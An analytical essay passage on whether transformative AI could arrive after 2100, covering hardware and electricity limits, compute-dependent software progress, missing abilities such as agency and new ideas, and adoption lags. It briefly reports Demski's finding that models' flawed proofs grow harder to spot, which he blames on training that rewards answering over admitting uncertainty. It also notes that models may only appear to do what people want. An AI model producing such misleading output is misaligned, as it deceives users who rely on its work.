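Another commenter replied that the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady because expensive factories also produce more, and that chipmakers short of capital could build smaller factories and accept somewhat more expensive chips. The first commenter doubted that this would work, because much of the equipment doesn't scale down. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, cost about €150 million each in 2021, two and a half times as much as the previous kind. They make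 this light by vaporising droplets of tin with a laser, and a laser half as strong wouldn't produce any of it.

Stacking transistors in layers wouldn't help much either, because each layer needs its own passes through the machines and each pass adds a chance of ruining the chip. This argument comes from an informed but anonymous source who said that much of the evidence was proprietary, so it deserves some weight but not much.

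The commenter estimated that if rising factory costs drive all of the improvement in price-performance, holding those costs to a fixed share of the economy would lengthen the doubling time from 3.5 years to about 20. If that happened in 2050, the largest run in 2100 would be about 3 × 10^30 operations, slightly less than the cap on hardware allows.

Electricity supply is a tighter limit than the price figures suggest. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations on current chips draws about 100 megawatts for three months. On equally efficient chips, one of 10^34 operations would draw about 2,000 terawatts over the same period, hundreds of times the rate at which the world generates electricity. If the electricity supply grew ninefold by 2100 and one run could use 1% of it, chips would still need to be about 6,000 times more efficient.

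That is nearly four orders of magnitude, so the cap in the conservative analysis looks reasonable once power is taken into account, although Karnofsky thought it too cautious. Cotra listed technologies that might get around such limits, including optical, reversible and quantum computing, but none yet competes with ordinary chips for training AI.

Memory could also limit chip performance, because faster arithmetic doesn't help a processor that is waiting for data. AI Impacts found that the price of computer memory had been halving about every 4.2 years since 2010. But memory doesn't seem to be the main constraint at present. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an Epoch AI index that also counts memory and communication between chips, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

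### Whether software slows down too

Karnofsky expects slower hardware progress to lead people to put more effort into software, while Barnett expects it to slow software progress too. This disagreement matters more than the choice between 2.5 and 3.5 years, since software now contributes almost as much to AI progress as hardware does.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what follows if Barnett is entirely right. They used the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on their present quality and on the compute E that researchers spend on experiments:

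Y = F(A × C), and dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find and λ how much extra experiments help. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Given that record, the equations imply that if compute grows half as fast, time horizons will also grow half as fast.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under these projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay for 80% reliability is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the wait falls in the slow period. If each increase in compute also brings a smaller gain than the last, as their data faintly suggest, the delay even for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. Since the study appeared,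 METR has measured faster growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, so the dates are probably too late, but the gaps between them still indicate how much a compute slowdown would delay progress.

Whitfill and colleagues tested only part of their theory. Across two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, time horizons rose with training compute along nearly the same slope. Algorithms were constant within each family, so the test could not show whether slower growth in compute would slow the invention of new ones. Whitfill and colleagues assumed it would, and acknowledged that the assumption is contestable. Researchers at METR were less pessimistic in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They expected more investment in algorithms to make up for part of a compute slowdown.

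*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that software gains depend on hardware. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency was lost. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

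The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers, and it grew with scale. Transformers were about 8 times more efficient at one level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a higher one. When the results are extrapolated to the large models of 2023, this change and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data make up 88% of the improvement that could be explained, measured in orders of magnitude. If that is right, part of what looks like software progress comes from using more computing power and would fade as growth in computing power slowed. But the largest models tested had only 29 million parameters, so the 88% comes from a very long extrapolation.

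Researchers also need computing power to discover new algorithms, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues. Whether more or better researchers could make up for a lack of compute depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above one, extra researchers can largely make up for missing compute, but if it is near zero, they are of little use without more compute.

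*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this elasticity from the wages, staff numbers and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted heavily towards it, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. But useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. Experiments near that scale became more expensive relative to wages, and measuring compute by the number of such experiments it could run gives an elasticity of about zero.

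The first estimate supports Karnofsky and the second Barnett, and 27 observations are too few to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, which suggests a very different ratio. The second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the years, though a constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect it.

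In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still called the evidence inconclusive, and suggested asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff or with twice the compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI systems doing AI research, does not settle the question because it leaves out experimental compute.

AI systems that do research could offset slower growth in computing power by making research labour far more plentiful. Cunningham and colleagues calculated when AI progress would speed itself up without more staff or compute. Each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of model ability, would have to raise research productivity by 15%. They put the recent figure at no more than about 9%, but rising. So progress still depends on hardware, though AI labour may end that dependence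 before spending reaches its ceiling. AI researchers also run on chips, so slow hardware growth would limit how many could work unless better software reduced the computing power each one needs.

### How many years of delay

Slower hardware growth delays TAI more the later TAI would otherwise arrive. In the table, compute grows 3.3-fold a year until 2030, the recent rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for the world's stock of AI chips. After 2030 it grows only as fast as falling prices and a 3% annual rise in spending allow. Software efficiency now triples each year. In two columns its growth slows in proportion to hardware growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, and in the last it doesn't slow.

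| TAI date if present growth continued | Price halves every 2.5 years, software slows too | Price halves every 3.5 years, software slows too | Price halves every 3.5 years, software keeps its pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2049 | 2056 | 2039 |
| 2040 | 2069 | 2082 | 2047 |
| 2045 | 2088 | 2109 | 2056 |
| 2050 | 2108 | 2135 | 2065 |

If TAI would otherwise arrive in 2040, slower hardware growth would delay it by 7 years with software progress unaffected, or by 42 years with software progress slowing in proportion. Neither extreme is likely, since some software gains clearly depend on scale and some don't. If software progress slowed to half its present pace, TAI would arrive around 2060, 20 years later. That delay multiplies the time remaining by a slowdown factor of about 2.4, within a range of 1.5 to 4.

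These delays apply to forecasts that extrapolate the present trend. Bio Anchors already includes a ceiling on spending, so anyone who starts from its median of 2052 should add only the five to ten years that result from prices falling more slowly.

A 3.5-year halving time would not by itself delay TAI past 2100. On these assumptions, software would also have to slow as much as hardware, and present trends would have to point to TAI in about 2043 or later. If hardware also reached a physical limit in the 2060s, TAI would arrive after 2100 even if present trends pointed to a somewhat earlier date. If hardware kept improving and software kept half its present pace, TAI would arrive after 2100 only if present trends pointed to a date after about 2053.

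## Abilities that larger models may not supply

Forecasts based on computing power assume that some affordable amount of it, combined with better software, will produce a transformative model. Barnett's 2021 essay questioned that assumption. A model can improve at everything researchers measure and still lack something that running an economy requires.

### The chess analogy

A chess program wins by searching through possible moves, which was little help with other intellectual work, such as translating a letter or managing an office. Some early AI scientists had understandably expected a chess-playing machine to master such work, since a person who plays chess well can usually learn to do it. Barnett thought people were making the same mistake about GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. He expected its successors to do many impressive things, some of them surprising, but could not see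 how any of them would manage a corporation.

TsviBT (2023) gives a starker example of the same error in a later comment on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. A few keystrokes in a search engine can bring up a poem by Billy Collins, and anyone who ignored how the poem got there would conclude that computers had suddenly learned to write poetry.

One reader of Barnett's essay objected that programmers designed chess algorithms to win at chess, whereas self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its training data, is meant to produce representations useful for other tasks. Researchers can feed those representations into a model as simple as a linear regression and get good results on a new task. This is a real difference, and events since 2021 have favoured the objection, because the same language models now write software, solve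 mathematics problems and hold conversations. But these successes don't show that the representations are useful for every task.

Another reader complained that naming biases settles little, since one could equally accuse sceptics of ignoring techniques they haven't heard of. The analogy also gives no number of years, and it would have sounded equally good in 1980 or 2000.

### Whether a language model could run a company

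A third reader replied to Barnett's corporation example that evolution never trained humans to run corporations either, so the same argument would imply that humans can't run them. If enough training produces general reasoning, the remaining question is how much is enough, which Bio Anchors tries to answer. On this view, forecasters had not neglected generality.

Barnett replied that one could have said the same to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, if Shannon had claimed that enough brute-force search would solve translation. Barnett added that a model with the necessary intelligence might still not do what its owners wanted. The reader expected it to be fairly easy to make models that appear to do what people want, given how well prompts and training on human preferences already worked. It seemed much harder to make models that really do what people want and keep doing it.

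Barnett returned to the exchange two years later and withdrew part of his case. He thought AI might do something that looked very similar to a chief executive's job within perhaps five years. He no longer agreed with some of what he had written about generality and said he would probably rewrite that section completely. His remaining argument was mostly about adoption. He still held that companies would wait for strong evidence before trusting such a system. He had moved to medium timelines by then, though mainly because of other questions and the speed of recent progress.

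### Agency and common sense

Ege Erdil has a more specific list of missing abilities. He and Barnett compared their forecasts in a podcast episode released on 28 March 2025, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away? Disagreements on AGI Timelines*. Erdil expected it to take about 35 years for economic growth to exceed 5% a year. Barnett, by then the more optimistic of the two, expected it to take less than half as long.

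Erdil argued that mathematics and competitive programming are a tiny part of the economy, and that most jobs depend on what he calls agency: carrying out a plan, changing it when circumstances change, and doing simple things competently. In five years, models had gone from worse than nearly all human programmers to among the best in competitions, but he saw far less improvement in agency. Anthropic's model Claude had taken about 72 hours to get out of a cave in the video game Pokémon Red, although it had learned from enough walkthroughs that it could probably have told a stuck player what to do. Barnett had seen the same problem in Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, which kept rereading a page because it couldn't find the button for the next one.

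Erdil explained the pattern with a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy. If evolution has strongly optimised an ability, nearly everyone should have it to a similar degree, so small differences between people suggest that an ability is hard to reproduce in machines. People differ enormously at chess. Computers needed roughly a 100,000-fold gain in computing power and software to get from the level of a middling club player to that of a world champion, yet human brains vary little in size or energy use. Evolution therefore can't have optimised people much for chess. People differ far less in their ability to use a fork or, in Barnett's example, assemble IKEA furniture.

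Erdil called this a tendency with counterexamples, and language is a major one. Almost everyone speaks fluently, yet models mastered fluent conversation years before olympiad mathematics. They had an enormous supply of text to learn from, but nobody has a comparable record of people making plans, hitting obstacles and changing course. A shortage of data, which is easier to fix, may therefore explain the lag in agency just as well as evolution does.

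A steep, measured rise in agency would be the strongest evidence against Erdil, since he said he saw no clear trend to extrapolate. The closest thing to such a trend is METR's time horizon, which has grown exponentially since 2019. It bears on agency because a long task requires a system to keep to a plan. But METR measures software tasks, and TsviBT points out that laboratories trained 2024 models on short tasks with results that people can easily check, so success on similar tasks may overstate how capable a model is elsewhere.

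Reliability is also a problem because the time horizon counts tasks that a system completes only half the time, and few employers would accept that success rate from a person. *10-year timelines remain unlikely despite DeepSeek and o3* argues that popular examples of AI matching people compare only short stretches of human thought. Those stretches have since lengthened, but the objection still applies to work that takes months. A system that finished month-long projects in ordinary firms without help would answer this objection.

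Barnett suggested that AI had succeeded at games, language and mathematics in turn, which might leave only one or two major areas. Erdil replied that those successes had required computing power to grow by about nine orders of magnitude within a decade. Perhaps three more orders of magnitude would be affordable by 2030, enough for one more area, which might not be agency. If Erdil is right, slower hardware progress would also delay the missing abilities.

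Even so, Erdil's own dates fall well before 2100. In the podcast he put the automation of all remote work about 30 years away, down from his 2023 estimate of 40, and he later gave a median of 20. He had expected models to take about twice as long as they did to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, they were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. His argument supports dates decades later than the shortest forecasts, but he has never claimed that it supports a delay of a century.

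### New ideas about intelligence

TsviBT's argument could support a much longer delay. He thinks AGI probably needs several more significant ideas about intelligence, comparable to gradient descent, search or universal computation. Such ideas depend on a few exceptional thinkers, and many of the ideas must be found in order because each builds on the last. Hiring thousands of engineers to vary existing methods barely speeds up their discovery. Rapid growth in computing power is a good reason to expect AGI soon only if the other necessary inputs are growing as rapidly, and he thinks the supply of deep ideas is not growing that fast.

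In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with the alignment researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi argues that evolution found its ideas through a very long and varied search, and that humans have so far found few of them. Current models do poorly on new problems and need far more data than people do. Demski had noticed the difficulty with new problems himself. Models explained textbook category theory to him without a mistake, but made basic errors when he asked them to apply it in a slightly new way.

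Demski nevertheless expects rapid progress, because laboratories have already changed their methods twice. A model trained only to imitate text can't do much better than the people who wrote it. In 2022 OpenAI added training on human judgements of answers, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. In 2024 it added training on problems that a computer can check, so those problems no longer need a human judge. Demski also cites a small example of a model working out a general rule that nobody had told it. In that experiment, the model saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could then sometimes write the function's code.

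TsviBT said he would change his mind if an AI system invented many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, did insightful science by itself, or matched the language models of the time with 300 times less training data. For the first test, he had in mind something like a model being the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature. Success in mathematics competitions does not meet that test, because answering somebody else's question is different from inventing a concept. He would also not be impressed by a useful definition that turned up in a long list generated by a simple program.

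Demski found a related weakness when he asked models to prove new theorems. The proofs looked plausible but contained a basic error, usually assuming the conclusion. With each new version, the errors became harder to spot instead of disappearing. He blames training that rewards giving an answer over admitting uncertainty. If he is right, fixing this weakness would require a change in training rather than a new idea about intelligence.

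For science, a commenter proposed testing TsviBT's view by whether any language model would produce a new concept that a research field widely adopted within three years, by the middle of 2026. If TsviBT was right, none would. TsviBT roughly agreed, but made an exception for cases in which a model only helped someone find a concept. He would move his dates substantially earlier if a model produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often. Whether a model meets that standard is much harder to measure than its performance on a benchmark.

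Progress on the data test is partial. Demski points to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person encounters. Some of these models have reached the level of GPT-2, far below the standard TsviBT set. TsviBT also warned that somebody could technically pass his test by training a small model on the internal activity of a large one, which would prove nothing. He is right, but every such qualification makes his view harder to refute. Demski's median estimate of the time to superintelligence has varied from single-digit years to decades depending on whom he talked to last, a sign that the evidence does little to constrain even a well-informed person's estimate.

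TsviBT suggested modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe the time until several random events have happened one after another. Suppose that AGI needs k more ideas in sequence, and that each takes τ years on average. With x = 74/τ, the probability that the last idea arrives after 2100 is

e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

The table applies this formula to some illustrative values. Its last column assumes that AI systems halve every wait from now on.

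| Ideas still missing | Average wait for each | Chance the last comes after 2100 | If AI halves each wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 years | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 10 years | 14% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 10 years | 54% | 2% |
| 3 | 30 years | 55% | 13% |

A median after 2100 therefore requires that many ideas are missing or that each takes a very long time to find, and that AI gives little help in finding them. Demski's two changes of method came two years apart, and at that rate about 37 ideas would have to be missing for the search to last until 2100. TsviBT would not count those changes as significant ideas. Probability theory, gradient descent and universal computation emerged over about three centuries, so a wait of 30 years for each idea is not absurd.

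In 2023 TsviBT gave AGI a 3 to 10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years. If the yearly chance stayed at the level this implies over 15 years, there would be a 58 to 86% chance of AGI arriving after 2100. These percentages are higher than his view supports, because his model implies that the yearly chance rises as ideas accumulate, and he was urging people to prepare for AGI in 20 or 50 years.

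### Physical skill

Clumsy robots would not delay AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, because that definition leaves out mainly physical occupations. But they could delay TAI in the economic sense. Erdil cites an estimate that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of American wages, which would leave more than half of wages in jobs that must be done in person.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists robots among ten conditions for AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance that cheap, capable robots would exist by 2043 if the earlier conditions were met. They wrote that robots were still much worse than human bodies after decades of effort, but were improving, and that AGI would probably speed up the improvement.

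Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were less hopeful about learning. People acquire many skills through years of trial and error. An AI system that had to learn the same way would also take years, unless researchers found a way to simulate the experience or divide it among many machines. The pair gave researchers a 40% chance of doing so by 2043.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* illustrates the problem by comparing AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, because a computer can run millions of games and determine who won each one. Waymo's cars have been in development for about 20 years, because each stage needs painstaking trials on real roads. A crash can kill people or cause expensive damage, and developers can't speed up road trials as they can computer chess games.

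This is a good reason to expect robots to arrive later than software, but the gap could shrink. Robots can share what they learn, so 10,000 machines could together collect more than a year of experience in an hour. Better simulators would let more of the trials run on computers. A robot that assembled unfamiliar flat-pack furniture in ordinary homes, at about a human's speed and cost, would be strong evidence against a long delay. Progress in mathematics and programming is weak evidence about the length of the delay, because neither involves handling physical objects.

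### How long a gap could last

An ability that models lack today may delay TAI by only a few years. In competitive programming, models caught up with the best humans in about five years. A gap can last past 2100 only if 74 years of larger models, new training methods and cheaper experiments fail to close it, and AI systems will be doing part of the research for some of that time.

One participant in the debate with Demski compared AI progress to whack-a-mole, because another weakness appears each time researchers fix one. The participant concluded that nobody should expect AGI soon without a theory that covers all the weaknesses. Demski replied that capability researchers can keep trying until they succeed. He added that AI systems don't need every human ability to speed up AI research, only those used in that research. Estimates by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI's contribution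 to research productivity is growing but isn't yet large enough for AI progress to speed itself up.

Evolution is another reason to doubt that any obstacle is permanent. A commenter argued to TsviBT that because evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, the number of hard problems in the way must be finite. TsviBT answers that copying evolution's search on a computer would probably fail without new ideas, since simplified worlds tend to stop producing anything interesting. The search would also need a great deal of computing power, perhaps more than anyone can afford this century if hardware prices fall as slowly as Barnett expected.

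Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance of finding the algorithms by 2043, 40% for fast learning and 60% for robots. If work on all three went on in parallel, and each had the same chance of success in every later 20-year period, the probabilities by 2100 would be about 97%, 86% and 97%. That leaves roughly a 19% chance that at least one is still missing.

Their starting figures may be too low. A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* was surprised that the paper gives a 40% chance that no algorithm of 2043 could yield AGI with any amount of time and computing power. AI's mathematical ability has also advanced faster than Erdil expected, and other abilities may do the same. On the other hand, a constant rate of success is a generous assumption if nobody understands the remaining problem. The chance that a missing ability alone will hold back TAI until after 2100 seems to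 be about 10%, with a reasonable range of 3% to 25%. A higher figure requires a reason to think that AI systems will contribute little to finding the missing ideas, even after decades of improvement.

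## The time from a working system to a changed economy

Even if researchers give models every ability they now lack, firms and households still have to start using them. Barnett called the time this takes deployment lag, and economists call it the adoption lag. It hardly affects the date of AGI but delays TAI in the economic sense. The delay is shorter if firms have already reorganised around weaker systems before AGI exists.

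A working system takes time to change the economy because buyers want proof that it is reliable and may need other equipment before they can use it. They then have to reorganise work around it, retrain staff, and replace machines and buildings that still function. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows how much this time varies. Programmers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release, probably because they already had computers and could check a program by running it. Diagnostic systems that match doctors in research often need another three to five years for regulators to approve them, hospitals to integrate them and doctors to learn to use them. Experts expect use of self-driving vehicles to still be limited in 2030, partly because of infrastructure and cultural resistance.

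### Factory electrification

The electric motor is the standard example of a long lag. As History News Network recounts, light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet the economic historian Paul David (1990) found that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

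A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine. Shafts and belts carried its power to every machine at the same speed, so owners stacked the floors around the engine and arranged the work to suit the belts. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!) describes how owners at first replaced the steam engine with electric power and kept everything else. In the 1920s they began giving each machine its own motor, which let them lay out a factory in the order of the work.

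*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) concludes that the energy saved by electrifying factories was less important than the extra output from the same labour and capital. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) credits factories redesigned for electric power with the surge in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing between the 1910s and the 1920s.

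David's main explanation for the delay is that it didn't pay to replace a plant that still worked. An owner with a working steam plant compares its running costs with the full cost of a new factory, so electricity had to be much cheaper to justify scrapping the old plant. If owners replace equipment only when it wears out, and 5% of the remaining old equipment wears out each year, replacing half of it takes about 14 years.

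The comparison with factory electrification applies only partly to AI. A firm can try a language model on the computers it already has, without rebuilding an office. The slow reorganisation of work applies more closely, because a firm that gives AI tools to its existing departments and changes nothing else is like a factory that switched to electric power but kept its old system of belts.

### Measured lags

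Electrification was not unusually slow. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) puts the average at 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries, and *How do new technologies diffuse*, which adds newer computing and sustainable energy technologies, puts it at 41.

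Lags have shortened, although the fall from 47 years to 41 is poor evidence because the samples differ. Comin and Hobijn found directly that countries adopted newer technologies faster. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, measured how quickly countries that use a technology less catch up with those that use it more. The gap closed by about 4% a year on average, a rate that halves it in 17 years. It closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

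Adding the 45-year average adoption lag to the date of AGI would still be a mistake. The average overstates the delay because it covers many poor countries that adopt late, while gross world product depends mostly on large economies that adopt earlier. But it also understates the delay, because a country can adopt a technology decades before using it heavily. *How do new technologies diffuse* finds that developing economies use technologies only about half as intensively as advanced ones, even after adopting them.

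The starting date matters at least as much. The studies count the 45 years from invention, when most technologies were still crude, so part of that time went into improving them. A 45-year lag would end in 2067 if it began with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and in 2105 if it began with an AGI built in 2060. The later date assumes that nobody learns anything useful about adopting AI before 2060.

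### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case for a long lag. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies despite their enormous effects. In his slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

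*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which the two published later that year, divides the process into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a better model removes only some of these limits. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology because of institutional obstacles, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising.

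Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI often speeds up parts of a job that aren't causing the delay. Earlier software has already made many office tasks quick, so the remaining delays tend to come from regulation or other people. In law and scientific research, competition can absorb the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many briefs, the court may not settle the case any sooner. Testing also slows adoption. According to The Deep View, the essay says that organisations still use decades-old statistical methods to predict crime and insurance risk, mainly because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation that might arise.

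This argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should make anyone more or less sympathetic to their view. Benchmark results therefore can't refute it. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves, but they expect most obstacles to lie outside the technology, where better design can't remove them.

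They don't forecast a date after 2100, and "decades" could easily end by 2060. The comparison with electricity raises a bigger problem for anyone who expects TAI this century. Electricity changed nearly every factory and home, but world output never came close to growing 20% a year as a result. If AI's effects are about as large as electricity's, TAI in the economic sense never arrives, however fast firms adopt AI.

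### How bottlenecks limit growth

Economists have a formal reason to expect modest growth even after machines do most of the work. A restaurant with an infinitely fast cook can serve only as many meals as the waiters can carry. Tasks like these are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks "weak links". Written as a sum over tasks, their production function is

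Y = Z × [Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, αᵢ is the importance of that task, and Z is general productivity. The last symbol, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks rather than between researchers and computing power. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the term for a task shrinks towards zero as its output grows. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. The terms for those tasks vanish, and total output rises by a factor of

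(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

With σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, making 90% of the economy free gives 10^(0.3/0.7), or about 2.7. Spread over 20 years, that adds 5% a year to growth, far below the threshold for TAI. The result depends heavily on σ:

| Share of the economy that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
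| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

Some evidence supports the low value of σ. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.3, along with individual estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. In their model, σ must be lower than that elasticity because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks. They also note that chips now hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computing equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. If computing substituted easily for other things, that share should have risen.

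However, the factor of 2.7 assumes that workers whose tasks are automated do nothing else. If people did every task at first and then all moved to the remaining 10%, each of those tasks would get ten times as much labour. Output would then rise 27-fold instead of 2.7-fold, or about 25% a year over 15 years. The actual increase would fall somewhere in between, because a displaced accountant can't become an electrician right away. The bottleneck would be much less severe if people could quickly learn the work that machines can't do.

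Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas allow more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth in income per person reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is close to 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always require people, the model's growth rate in this second case keeps rising without limit and income becomes infinite before 2060, which is impossible in a real economy.

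The slower simulation is a worked-out model in which TAI arrives after 2100, if at all. In its central case, growth per person eventually approaches 19% a year, close to the bottom of Cotra's range, but the transition lasts far beyond this century. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, summarises an earlier draft as saying that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti attach no probability to the slower simulation, so it isn't quite the forecast Karnofsky was asking for. They call their two simulations extremes and expect something in between.

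The simulations also rely on ChatGPT to measure past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked its research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one at various dates. From these answers, they estimate that machines' productivity in American business grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If automation really proceeded half as fast as ChatGPT judged, the estimated gap falls to 0.1 points.

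A more basic objection is that automation will come earlier than even the fast simulation allows. Bayesian Investor makes this objection in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The production function can't settle this disagreement, because it shows what happens while some tasks still need people, but not how long those tasks will need them. Jones says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links.

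If machines could do every task, including the physical ones, human labor would no longer be a bottleneck. Part of the delay from bottlenecks is therefore the same delay that comes from missing abilities, especially from slow progress in robotics. A forecaster who has already allowed several decades for machines to gain those abilities would count those decades twice by adding them here.

### An AGI that finds its own work

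AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected more directly to the historical comparison in his reply to Barnett's 2021 essay. An ordinary technology needs people who know how to use it and people who decide to use it. In Byrnes's view, an AGI that could do nearly every part of a human job better and more cheaply would need neither. He compared it to a highly educated, very skilled immigrant, who finds a job in weeks rather than decades. If existing firms were reluctant to hire it, it could start companies, build factories, sell products and invest the profits in more companies.

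This is a strong reply to the parts of the lag that come from training and reorganisation. An AGI could plan a firm's reorganisation, connect the software and teach the staff, whereas a dynamo couldn't redesign the factory around itself. Firms reluctant to adopt AGI would also lose customers to cheaper rivals. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a similar position, that past technologies are a poor guide to one that can speed up its own adoption.

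However, the immigrant in the comparison can do physical work. Another reader of the essay pointed out that many important uses of AGI, such as driving cars or replacing fast-food workers, need physical equipment. The same reader calculated that if AGI replaced all the work Americans did from home in 2020, an average of 5.8 days a month, within a single year, output would rise by 29%, barely enough for one year of TAI-level growth. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, making 29% of the economy free would raise output by only 16%. Starting a new company does not remove the need for physical equipment, since the company would also need buildings, machines and electricity.

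Scott Alexander's estimate allows for both arguments. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, he defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten.

Alexander starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He halves that to about ten years because AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure, including AI companies' revenue. Companies that adopted computers had to hire technicians and security specialists, but AGI could do that work itself. If AGI takes longer than ten years to spread, he thinks legal barriers will almost certainly be the reason. He also expects AI to surpass the best human experts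 in most fields before ordinary AGI has finished spreading, which would speed up the rest of the process.

His gap ends well before TAI in the economic sense, though. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work makes up about a third of American output. If half of that work became free and nothing else changed, output would rise by only 8%. For growth to reach 25% a year, AI would have to take over much more of the economy or speed up research enough to transform the rest.

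### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Byrnes's argument is about systems that can take over whole jobs, so the adoption of less capable tools is only indirect evidence about it. It is more direct evidence about Alexander's claim that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. Anthropic (2025) reports that 40% of American employees use AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that AI reached in two years a level of use that took the internet about five. Anthropic sells AI, but the comparison is plausible because AI runs on computers and networks that people already have.

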